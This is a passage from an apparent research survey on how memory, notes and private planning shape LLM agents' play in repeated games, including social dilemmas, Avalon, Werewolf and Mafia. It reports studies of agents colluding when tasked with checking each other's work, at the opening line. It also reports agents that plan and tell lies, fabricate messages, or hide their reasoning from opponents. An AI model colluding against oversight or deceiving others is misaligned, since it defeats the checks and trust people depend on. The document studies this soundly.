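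*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a different repeated task, in which two agents check each other's work. It found that deleting only the agents' private reflections left most of their collusion in place, while wiping their whole memory ended it.

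## Experiments with longer transcripts or private planning instead of notes

Notes give an agent a record of earlier rounds, and writing them lets it do more reasoning before its next move. Either could change play on its own. Some researchers have varied only the record, by showing agents more or fewer past rounds. Others have let agents plan in private before each move.

### More visible rounds, less cooperation

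The agents in *The Memory Curse* kept no notes. Seven open-weight models each played four social dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. Every prompt contained the moves and payoffs from a window of past rounds, the 99 per cent chance of another round, and an instruction to maximise the agent's total long-run payoff. Each model played each game three times at each window length. The agent reasoned briefly in writing before choosing a move, and the next prompt included the move but not the reasoning.

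One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players has one point per round to keep or put into a pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among all three. A contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2 points, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points and mutual defection gives each 4, but a player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

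As the window grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed above 90 per cent at every window length in that range. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for six of the 28 combinations.

| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 21 |
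| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 58 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 33 | 46 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 4 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 57 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 22 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 38 | 35 |

Agents usually needed some record of earlier rounds to cooperate, and one or two rounds were often enough. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma moves with a two-round window and 20.6 per cent with an 80-round window. Its average payoff fell from 189 points per round to 114, where mutual cooperation gives 200 and mutual defection 100. But five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception in the prisoner's dilemma at every window from one round upwards, and Mistral-7B fell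 only from 96.9 to 85.3 per cent. In the trust game, six of the seven models cooperated less with longer windows.

Even a fairly short record can do harm. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's decline came when the window grew from three rounds to five, which added two lines to the prompt.

The cooperation rate can also exaggerate the harm from longer transcripts. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 88.9 per cent of traveller's dilemma moves with two visible rounds and 8.0 per cent with 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The players had apparently settled on claims of 4, which count as failures to cooperate even though they yield almost as high a payoff as claims of 5.

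*The Memory Curse* suggests that an occasional defection provokes retaliation and a long window keeps both visible for many rounds. A short window soon drops them, whereas the false entries discussed earlier could keep two players punishing each other indefinitely. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the trust game fits this account. It proposed cooperating to break a run of defections when it could see two rounds, but when it could see 80, it observed that the other player always defected and decided to keep defecting too.

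Chance events early in a game would then matter a lot, and runs with identical settings did end very differently. In the traveller's dilemma with a 40-round window, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 per cent cooperation with a standard deviation of 46.6. One run with almost constant cooperation and two with almost none would produce these figures.

### Testing the cause

A longer window adds both length and information to the prompt. To separate their effects, the experimenters kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves.

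| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 |

Cooperation rose even though the prompt still contained 80 rounds, so length alone cannot explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with the invented history than with a plain two-round window. The invented rounds therefore seem to have hidden old defections and also given the agents false evidence that the other player could be trusted.

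In the traveller's dilemma, the experimenters compared invented histories of pure cooperation with histories that mixed the highest and lowest claims in roughly the same proportions as actual play. With two real rounds in each case, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8 per cent of moves after the cooperative history and 3.1 per cent after the mixed one.

The experimenters also counted words in the agents' reasoning, comparing terms about the future, such as "reputation" and "long-term", with terms about risk and past patterns. At 80 rounds, terms about the future made up 50 per cent of these terms in the ten stable combinations and 34 per cent in the other 18. Agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, so this difference does not show that thinking ahead protects cooperation.

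To test the idea directly, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from public goods games, chosen for reasoning about the future, not for the move that followed. With an 80-round window, cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. It also rose in the three games absent from the training data, from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the traveller's dilemma.

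The training also raised cooperation in the trust game with a two-round window, from 37.8 to 92.1 per cent, so its effect was not limited to long histories. Because 98 per cent of the passages selected for forward-looking reasoning had ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate rather than to reason about the future. Training a second copy on cooperative reasoning that never mentions the future would help to separate these explanations. The fine-tuned model played only against copies of itself, so it is unknown whether it would still punish a player who exploited it.

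In a third test, agents chose a move without writing any reasoning. *The Memory Curse* highlights the game in which this made the most difference for each model. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated in 6.9 per cent of trust game moves with reasoning and 100 per cent without it, both with 80 visible rounds. The average over all 28 combinations, calculated from the paper's results, is less dramatic:

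| | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.2% | 50.0% | 27.2 points |
| No written reasoning | 75.3% | 60.4% | 14.9 points |

Removing the reasoning roughly halved the decline. It hardly helped GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model's cooperation still fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent. Gemma-3-12B did worse without reasoning in the public goods game. At 80 rounds, it contributed in 53.0 per cent of moves with reasoning and in none without it.

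Some of the results without reasoning look unreliable. Gemma contributed in 79 per cent of public goods moves with a three-round window but never with two or five rounds. Several other models also jump towards their results with reasoning at three rounds, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt. The averages above exclude them.

### Short and long memories in the same group

Agents may all gain when they all forget old defections, but an agent that forgets while the others remember can lose. In one version of the public goods game, an agent that saw only the last two rounds played with two agents that saw 80. With GPT-OSS-20B, the agent with the shorter window contributed in 37.7 per cent of rounds and the other two in 5.0 per cent.

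At these rates, the agent with the short window earned about 0.86 points per round and the others about 1.19. The short-window agent would have earned 1 point per round if nobody had contributed. For the other models, the gap in contributions ranged from 21.8 percentage points with Mistral-7B to almost nothing with Llama-3.3-70B, whose agents nearly always contributed.

In the trust game, the agent with the longer window also cooperated less than its partner, by 10 to 28 points across five models. But the player with the short window was always player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs, so part of the gap could come from the role rather than the memory. The public goods game does not have this problem because all three players face the same choice.

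These results make it harder to use cooperation as a measure of good play. An agent whose notes omit old defections may restore cooperation with a willing partner, but it may also keep contributing to a group that exploits it.

### People and training

People may also cooperate less when they see too much of the past. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with human players. According to *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), it found that histories of intermediate length could support more cooperation than longer ones. *The Memory Curse* attributes the decline among people to old noise and grudges. It also notes that people ordinarily keep a compressed record of events, whereas its agents received every visible round verbatim.

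Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's training affects how it responds to history. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and often train it further using preferences or rewards. Liu and colleagues compared released models from these three stages in seven families, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each model played 200 rounds while seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40.

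On average across six two-choice games, the longer window lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points for base models, 8.1 points after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.9 points after the further training. Cooperation fell in only two of the seven families at the base stage, but in all seven at both later stages. Most of the change thus appeared after fine-tuning, though its size is uncertain. Based on the spread across families, a 95 per cent interval for the extra decline after fine-tuning runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points.

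Base models may respond less to history partly because they respond less to the prompt in general. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, they cooperated on average in 53 to 54 per cent of moves at every level of benefit, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice. The fine-tuned models cooperated in 13 to 16 per cent. Because the base models' choices are nearly random, a small decline in their cooperation would not mean that they handle a record better.

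Further training can also restore cooperation without removing the sensitivity to history. In the Nemotron-Cascade family, a later round of instruction-following training raised cooperation with both the short and the long window, but cooperation still fell more from the short window to the long one than it did in the base model.

Liu and colleagues also gave models saved records from earlier public goods games and compared their choices with those of models that saw no record. When the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, the record lowered contributions by 16.3 points in fine-tuned models and 22.0 points in models trained further. When the prompt identified the round as the last, the reductions were 15.7 and 12.0 points.

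In a final round, an agent that cares only about its own points should keep them rather than contribute, whatever happened before. If models still reacted to the record in that round, it would suggest that they punish past behaviour even when punishment can no longer influence anyone. But the final-round results varied so much across families that neither average clearly differs from zero.

### Summaries against full conversations

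Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, changed the form of the record agents saw rather than the number of rounds it covered. In each game, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. Some saw the whole conversation so far, including their own earlier replies and the reasoning in them. Others saw a list of results from every past round.

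The researchers call this list a summary, but the program wrote it, not the agent, and it included all the results. The full conversation differed mainly in containing the agent's own past reasoning, so the experiment tests whether keeping that reasoning verbatim helps.

In the first network, 18 agents chose between two equally good routes that became slower as more agents used them. The best split for everyone was nine on each. In an average round, about 15 per cent of agents with the full conversation were on the less crowded route, compared with about 40 per cent of those with the summary. Agents with the full conversation also changed routes more often. Since all 18 ran the same model, many could notice the same traffic jam and move to the same alternative in the next round.

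The second network added a free link between the two routes, which turned the game into a social dilemma. A driver always earned at least 30 points more by taking the link, but if all 18 took it, each earned 40 points instead of the 100 they would have earned by ignoring it and splitting evenly between the routes. The experimenters also varied whether agents saw everyone's choices or only their own, and whether they saw their points or their regret, meaning the extra points the best route would have earned them. The table gives the average number of drivers who took the link.

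| Information about past rounds | Full conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own points | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices and points | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices and regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. The only equilibrium has all 18 drivers on the link, so the summary brought agents closer to equilibrium in every row, and it generally lowered their earnings. Removing text from the prompt made play more stable but less cooperative in this game. With the two-route network, the same change helped everyone.

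After reading the agents' replies, Goodyear and colleagues suggest that the full conversation led agents to focus too much on the previous round. Unlike a guess about traffic, which needs to change when traffic does, a secret has to stay the same. In the Hangman experiments, retaining all of its old reasoning was among the best ways for an agent to keep a secret.

A record can also make little difference when the agent is limited by something other than missing information. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested models on a picture game in which a player must give a clue that some, but not all, of the others understand. Access to earlier play slightly helped models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a large proportion of clues were still too obvious.

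### Planning before the move

*Effect of Private Deliberation* (2024), by researchers at the University of Zagreb, tested a "private agent" that could hide its thoughts from its opponent. The agent considered each option step by step inside double curly brackets, then wrote a message for the other player. The program removed the bracketed text before passing the message on. The agent could still see its private thoughts from the last two rounds, so they served as simple notes with a two-round limit.

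The private agent played 15-round games against an agent whose reasoning was public. Each game ran ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a lower score was better, the private agent averaged 1.43 with GPT-4, while its opponent averaged 3.76. The private agent also did better in the stag hunt, a game that rewards joint action, scoring 9.32 points to its opponent's 4.40. In a pure coordination game, both agents averaged 0.98.

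The agents differed in more than privacy. The private agent's prompt included instructions to outsmart its opponent and reason step by step, while the public agent's prompt included neither. The results therefore cannot separate the effects of secrecy, competitive instructions, extra reasoning and access to old thoughts. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same instructions and the same time to think, then save the private thoughts of only one.

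The scores against a tit-for-tat program are also problematic. The private agent averaged 2.71 and tit-for-tat 2.46, which would mean that tit-for-tat won. But tit-for-tat cannot beat its opponent in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, because it defects only after the other player has defected. The labels may be reversed, or the program may not have played tit-for-tat exactly.

Later experiments used private plans to study deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, divided every round into a private plan, a public announcement and an action. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, played six games for ten rounds. If an agent announced one action and took another, the experimenters could check its plan to see whether it had already intended to do so.

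When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to do so in their private planning. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of broken announcements were planned. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, the figure was at least 96 per cent in both the diner's dilemma, in which people who share a restaurant bill are tempted to order expensive meals, and El Farol, in which a bar is worth visiting only if it is not too crowded. These percentages give the share of lies that were planned. How often agents lied varied by game, and the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

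In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. This produced payoff differences of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Stored plans cannot have started these differences, because no agent could have read an old plan by then.

The high share of planned lies may depend on the three-stage design. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, reports a related experiment in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could write freely or stay silent. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The experiment produced 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

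Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for agents with competing goals and 19.31 per cent in mixed groups. Agents with competing goals were not necessarily more honest, because they also withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. As the settlement's resources ran down, fabrication became two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones.

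Planning also differed between the groups. Of the rounds that the experimenters classified as premeditated or impulsive, about 19 per cent were premeditated when agents had aligned goals and 80 per cent when their goals were competitive. Between 61 and 93 per cent of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information. In a game that requires an announcement every round, an agent cannot stay silent, so one that intends to withhold information may lie instead.

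Both studies compare an agent's plan with what it then says or does in the same round. They show that private plans can reveal intentions, but not whether rereading old plans changes later moves. The deception rates also don't show whether asking for a plan makes agents more deceptive. Testing that would require running the same game with and without the planning step.

The closest evidence on that question comes from *The Memory Curse*, whose agents also reasoned out of sight of the other player. With 80 rounds visible, asking for written reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, raised it in four and left it unchanged in seven. Asking for reasoning can therefore change how agents play even if the program discards the text. So an experiment on notes needs a comparison group that writes notes but never rereads them. The single-seller pricing test had such a group, but Lin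 and Hou's poker experiment did not.

### Whether short notes would avoid the harm

Several experiments come close to testing self-written notes in place of a long transcript in a social dilemma, but none does exactly that. In *From Player to Master*, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher with its own notes than with the transcript in both poker and rock-paper-scissors, but neither game was a social dilemma, and the agents received their notes between games. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, a single seller did better with notes and a price table than with the table alone, but it had no opponent to forgive or punish. Drivers in the two-route network did better with a program's summary than with the full conversation. The routing game with an extra link was a social dilemma, but there too a program wrote the summary, which made agents less cooperative.

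The experiments with invented histories give a reason to doubt that brevity alone would help. Agents cooperated or defected according to the content of the record, and a short note can describe the same defections. "B always defects, so keep defecting" is shorter than 80 rounds of moves and leaves less room for doubt. It could also last longer, because a defection drops out of an 80-round window after 80 rounds, while a sentence in the notes may survive every update. Each update also prompts the model to reason about the record again, and written reasoning made the decline worse on average.

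Notes could help if they recorded how to return to cooperation. An agent might write that a run of defections began with one isolated move, that its own retaliation kept the run going, and that it should try cooperating in the next round. An agent could work this out from the moves in the transcript, but GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma often failed to act on them. Results from the fine-tuned Mistral model suggest that attention to the future can change play, though fine-tuning is a much stronger intervention than adding a sentence to the prompt.

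Long records do not always prevent cooperation. Pricing agents running on GPT-5.2 kept prices above the competitive level when they could see 100 periods of data, though their notes may have helped them do so. The models in *The Memory Curse* and *CoopShift* are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may respond differently to a long transcript.

A direct test would use one repeated social dilemma and give each group of agents a different record of play: the last two rounds, an 80-round transcript, a program's summary of those 80 rounds, or the agents' own notes. Every agent would write a private plan before moving, but only the agents with notes would see what they had written earlier. Some opponents would need to respond well to forgiveness and others to exploit it, because notes that help against one kind may hurt against the other.

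## Notes carried from one game to the next

Notes from an earlier game can describe particular players ("Diana bluffs when she is behind") or give general advice about play ("Find out what the other side wants before making an offer"). Singla and colleagues carried over poker notes from an earlier tournament, with mixed results. Those notes could contain both kinds of information, which other experiments have tested more or less separately.

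### Reputations in repeated Avalon

Avalon is a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes two or three players for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. The players on the mission then secretly choose success or failure, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Good players must choose success, while evil players can sabotage the mission or wait for a later one. The good team wins after three successful missions, unless an evil player then guesses who Merlin is. The evil team also wins if three missions fail.

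In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games with GPT-5.1 agents. After each game in the conditions with memory, the program revealed every role. Each agent then wrote a short assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player. In later games, the agent saw its last three self-assessments and all of its observations. Players kept their names across games, but the program drew new roles each time.

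| Games | Players per game | Notes from earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | Low, medium or high |

The agents brought up past games when they argued about teams. A search of the 50-game series for phrases such as "last game" and "track record" found 105 references to earlier games. In game 23, for instance, Eve preferred to start with Alice and Bob because that pair "historically plays a bit more conservatively".

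To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana had the most, and Bob and Eve had the fewest. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana took 150 places on approved missions, 46 per cent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve took. The gap was still 38 per cent when Ellawela left out the times that leaders chose themselves.

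In their notes, agents described the same player differently depending on its role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. For Alice the counts were 28 and 1, and for Eve 16 and 1. A player is good in about three games out of five, an imbalance far too small to explain these counts. But the agents wrote the notes after learning everyone's role. They may have judged the same behaviour more kindly once they knew the player was good, so the counts do not show that they could tell good players from evil ones during a game.

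A player's role in one game also doesn't predict its role in the next. Notes could still help if they recorded a difference in style, such as Bob talking less when evil. However, all five agents ran the same model with the same prompts, so any lasting differences between them had to come from their names, their notes or chance. A player who happened to be assigned a good role in most of the first 20 games would have received more praise without deserving more trust later. Bob warned about this in game 35, saying that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

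The link between reputation and team places may have other causes too. With only two players in each group, a general preference for Alice, whose name comes first in the alphabet, could produce much of the gap. The games without notes could help check this, but Ellawela does not report how often each player joined a team in them.

### Did the good team gain?

A place on a mission isn't a gain in itself. If the trusted player is good, the whole good team benefits, but if the player is evil, a good reputation is an opportunity for sabotage. Ellawela does not report win rates by reputation. The closest evidence is a comparison of the two sets of 60 games, which gives the number of wins for the evil team in ten games of each size:

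| Players | Evil wins with notes | Evil wins without notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

The good team won 20 games with notes and 12 without. Notes might well help the good team more than the evil team, since evil players usually know their partners from the start. But a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven even if all the games were independent, which games that share notes are not. In five-player games, the size used for the reputation results, the evil team won six out of ten with or without notes. The agents plainly treated one another differently because of what they remembered, but it is uncertain whether this made the good team win more often.

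Longer reasoning made evil players more likely to let early missions succeed in order to build trust. They did this in none of six games at low effort, five of six at medium effort and four of six at high effort. The combined rate for medium and high effort was 75 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in a larger set of low-effort games. The 18 games across the three effort levels all used notes, so they do not show whether more reasoning makes notes more useful.

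### How finished games become lessons

The memory bank in *MEMO* holds advice about a game, not about named players. *MEMO* starts with eight candidate contexts, each a different set of instructions for the same model. In each of five generations, every candidate plays 50 games against a copy of the model that has only the default instructions. A rating system ranks the candidates and marks down those whose ratings are uncertain, so a few lucky wins are not enough to survive. The best candidates are kept, and the model writes replacements for the rest. Some replacements are random edits towards a playing style, such as aggressive or cautious, and others are edits based on the lessons in the bank.

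The lessons come from a sample of each generation's games. The model reviews the positions, moves and result, and writes down what worked, what failed and why. It then compares each new lesson with those already in the bank. If a similar one exists, it merges the two into a more general or more practical version; otherwise it adds the new lesson. If the new lesson contradicts an old one, it removes both.

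Removing both of two contradictory lessons keeps conflicting advice out of the prompt, but one bad lesson can cause the deletion of a sound one that many games support. Two opposite lessons might also both be right, against different opponents. It is unclear how often the model applied this rule, because the printed prompt lists duplicates and entries without usable advice for removal but does not mention contradictions.

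In the next generation, six of the eight candidates get a sample of the lessons added to their instructions, and the model consults the bank when it rewrites instructions. The other two candidates get no lessons by design, so they keep trying approaches that the bank might discourage. In a tuning test on one of the games, the win rate was 61.1 per cent when three quarters of the candidates had lessons, compared with 46.0 per cent when all did and 32.0 per cent when none did.

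After 2,000 practice games, the method keeps the best context. The agent then uses it unchanged against three other models, so any gain comes from general advice rather than notes on those opponents. The table shows the percentage of games won with the default instructions and with this optimised context.

| Game | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation (trading goods) | 31.3 → 54.9 | 24.0 → 48.0 |
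| Two Dollar (splitting a sum) | 32.2 → 52.4 | 17.1 → 48.4 |
| Kuhn poker | 39.1 → 55.6 | 45.3 → 60.0 |
| Briscola (a card game with trumps) | 0.3 → 42.7 | 2.8 → 31.1 |
| Simple Tak (connecting two edges of a board) | 21.4 → 41.8 | 15.1 → 34.0 |
| Average | 25.1 → 49.5 | 20.9 → 44.3 |

About a third of GPT-4o-mini's average gain comes from Briscola, where it almost never won with the default instructions. Asking it to reason step by step, without any lessons, raised its win rate to 30.4 per cent. Prompting it to explore several lines of reasoning raised the rate to 45.1 per cent, slightly higher than with the optimised context. Its poor results in Briscola seem to have come more from a lack of careful reasoning than from a lack of experience.

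### What the memory bank contributed

An ablation on three of the games separates the effect of the memory bank from that of the other parts of the method. Prompt search makes candidate contexts compete with each other. Replay starts some practice games from positions in earlier ones, favouring rare positions. The figures are GPT-4o-mini's win rates in per cent.

| Parts in use | Two Dollar | Kuhn poker | Briscola | Average |
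|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 39.1 | 0.3 | 23.8 |
| Prompt search | 24.7 | 54.7 | 2.0 | 27.1 |
| Memory bank | 34.2 | 42.0 | 26.3 | 34.2 |
| Prompt search and replay | 32.0 | 54.2 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| Prompt search and memory bank | 48.7 | 57.2 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| All three | 52.4 | 55.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |

The bank added 10.4 percentage points on its own, 21.0 on top of prompt search, and 8.6 on top of prompt search and replay. It added less when replay was in use because the two have partly the same effect. Replay likewise added 14.5 points to prompt search without the bank but only 2.1 with it.

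The bank's contribution also varied by game. In Kuhn poker, prompt search alone produced nearly the whole gain. In Briscola, replay could largely substitute for the bank. The strongest evidence for stored lessons comes from Two Dollar, where the bank added 24.0 points to prompt search and 20.4 points to prompt search with replay. Three complete runs of the full method in this game ranged from 46.0 to 62.7 per cent, a spread smaller than either gain.

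The lessons suggest why they help in negotiation. The rules of Simple Negotiation do not mention that the two players value the same goods differently. The model worked this out and wrote that a player should ask about the other's priorities before making an offer. In Two Dollar, the players must agree on how to divide two dollars within 20 rounds or get nothing, and one lesson was to use the limited time to press for a deal. Advice like this applies in almost every game. General advice can also help when information is hidden, since a player who cannot calculate the best move can still follow a rule about when to bet or when to save a trump.

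In Simple Tak, both players see the whole board, and the right move depends on exactly where the stones are. A reminder to block the opponent does not specify which square to play. In this game, training the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards moves from won games, worked better than optimising the context, reaching 47.3 per cent compared with 34.0 per cent.

*MEMO* reports larger gains in negotiation and hidden-information games in general, but five games are too few to establish this. Simple Tak is the only one of the five without hidden information. Kuhn poker has hidden information but showed the smallest gain for both models, perhaps because luck with the cards leaves less room for improvement. In Briscola, reinforcement learning won more often than the optimised context.

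### Copying a winner's moves in StarCraft II

An agent can also store successful moves instead of written lessons. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, tested this in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. Their agent, EpicStar, looks up what a past winner did at the same point in a similar situation and usually does the same. From time to time, the model proposes new actions, which the agent uses when the record has no action to copy.

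The record came from five wins by a rule-based program, so EpicStar used another player's experience instead of notes on its own games. With GPT-4o-mini, it won 67.5 per cent of 40 games against the built-in opponent at level 5 and 30.0 per cent at level 6. Without the model's new proposals, it won 60.0 and 17.5 per cent. When Wu and Hu removed the prompts that connect past episodes with the current situation, it won 65.0 and 12.5 per cent. At level 6, the two reduced versions won five and seven fewer games out of 40 than the full version, which could be chance.

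Wu and Hu did not test EpicStar without its record of past games, because it would then work much like an earlier agent that summarises recent events. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, EpicStar won 57.5 per cent of its games at level 5 and the earlier agent won 55.0 per cent. At level 6 they won 15.0 and 8.3 per cent. The tests date from early 2025 and used models that are now old.

### Lessons for one player or for everyone

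*MEMO* combined lessons with a search for better instructions. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) changed only the lessons. In Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the hidden werewolves, who kill a player each night. Mittal added a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, and gave lessons only to that player. After each game, a model call could add lessons to the Jester's list of tactics to use or avoid, and the Jester in the next game read the list.

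In the first runs, with ten games per condition, the lessons raised the Jester's wins from three to seven with DeepSeek-V3.1 and from four to six with Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-4.1, the Jester's wins fell from seven to six. Mittal then ran more games with GPT-4.1 and shuffled the roles among the players' names, which had previously been fixed. In these games, the Jester won 20 of 32 without lessons and 28 of 30 with them. The earlier drop was probably due to the small sample or the fixed names.

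This is good evidence that lessons from past games can help an agent win, because only one player had them and the outcome measured was the result of the game itself. It is also the most favourable case, because the other players kept no notes and so could not learn to see through the Jester's tactics.

When everyone keeps notes, the group can get worse at the game's main task. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) reports on 7,416 games of Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf but without special roles, played almost entirely by Claude Haiku 4.5. After each game, every agent saw all the roles and rewrote its strategy notes for the next one. Roles and seats changed each time, which favoured general advice over notes on particular players.

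In the first games, played without notes, 91 per cent of citizens announced their role, but only 30 per cent of mafia members claimed to be citizens. Silence therefore suggested that a player was mafia, and the first day's vote picked a mafia member about three times as often as chance would. Within two generations of notes, citizens stopped announcing their role, and silence became less informative. The mafia tended to kill players who announced, so citizens had a reason to stop even though the announcements had helped their side.

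To test the notes themselves, Huang and Xiao placed fixed sets of them in new 16-player games. Groups with blank notes found the mafia more accurately than groups with any of six sets developed over sixty generations, and the difference was statistically clear for five of the six. Because both sides had notes, the notes might have made citizens worse at detection, mafia members better at hiding, or both. Citizens stopped announcing by the second generation, but the notes typically did not contain explicit advice to stop until about the nineteenth, so reading them would not have revealed the change early.

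### New opponents

Switching opponents partway through a series shows how much of an agent's notes apply only to one player. In *From Player to Master*, an agent played five games against one opponent and then five against another, keeping notes from the trained note-writer throughout. The table gives its average result in the last five games, measured as the margin over six rounds for rock-paper-scissors and in chips for poker.

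| What the agent started with | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No notes at any point | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Empty notes, updated after each game | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Notes from five games against someone else | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Notes from five games against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

Notes on the wrong opponent lowered the score in rock-paper-scissors. No move in that game is better than another until a player knows the opponent's habits, so old notes contain little except habits that no longer apply. In poker, notes on the wrong opponent added 1.23 chips per game, almost as much as notes on the right one. The old notes may have included advice that works against most weak players, and they gave the agent some guidance in its first game.

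In a second poker test in the same paper, scores fell as the opponent changed more often. The average was 2.03 chips against an unchanging opponent, 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. The note-writer waits for evidence before revising a belief, so a single lucky hand is less likely to mislead it, but its notes are out of date after a change of opponent. All three averages were still well above the score without notes.

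The agents in *MEMO* had practised only against their own model, so they also played against new opponents. Their results depended heavily on the opponent. In Simple Negotiation, GPT-4o-mini with its optimised context won 94.0 per cent of games against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but only 30.7 per cent against Grok 4 Fast.

### Other games

*MEMO* also tested whether a context from one game helps in another. If the lessons were mainly about the original game, they should help little elsewhere. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points, calculated from the results for GPT-4o-mini. When a context is used in the game it came from, the gains are mostly smaller than in the main results, apparently because these contexts came from a version without replay.

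| Game played | Context from the same game | Average for contexts from the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation | +15.6 | +3.4 |
| Two Dollar | +16.5 | +1.7 |
| Kuhn poker | +18.1 | +17.2 |
| Briscola | +38.1 | +5.5 |
| Simple Tak | +9.3 | +11.1 |

In both negotiation games, only a context from the same game helped much, which is consistent with the model having learned something specific about bargaining. In Kuhn poker and Simple Tak, contexts from other games worked about as well as those from the same game. Much of that improvement probably came from broadly useful instructions, such as to consider the opponent's next move and to format moves correctly. Each result rests on 50 games, so individual results can be off by ten points or more. The test also transferred instructions and lessons together, so their effects can't be separated.

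### Stronger models

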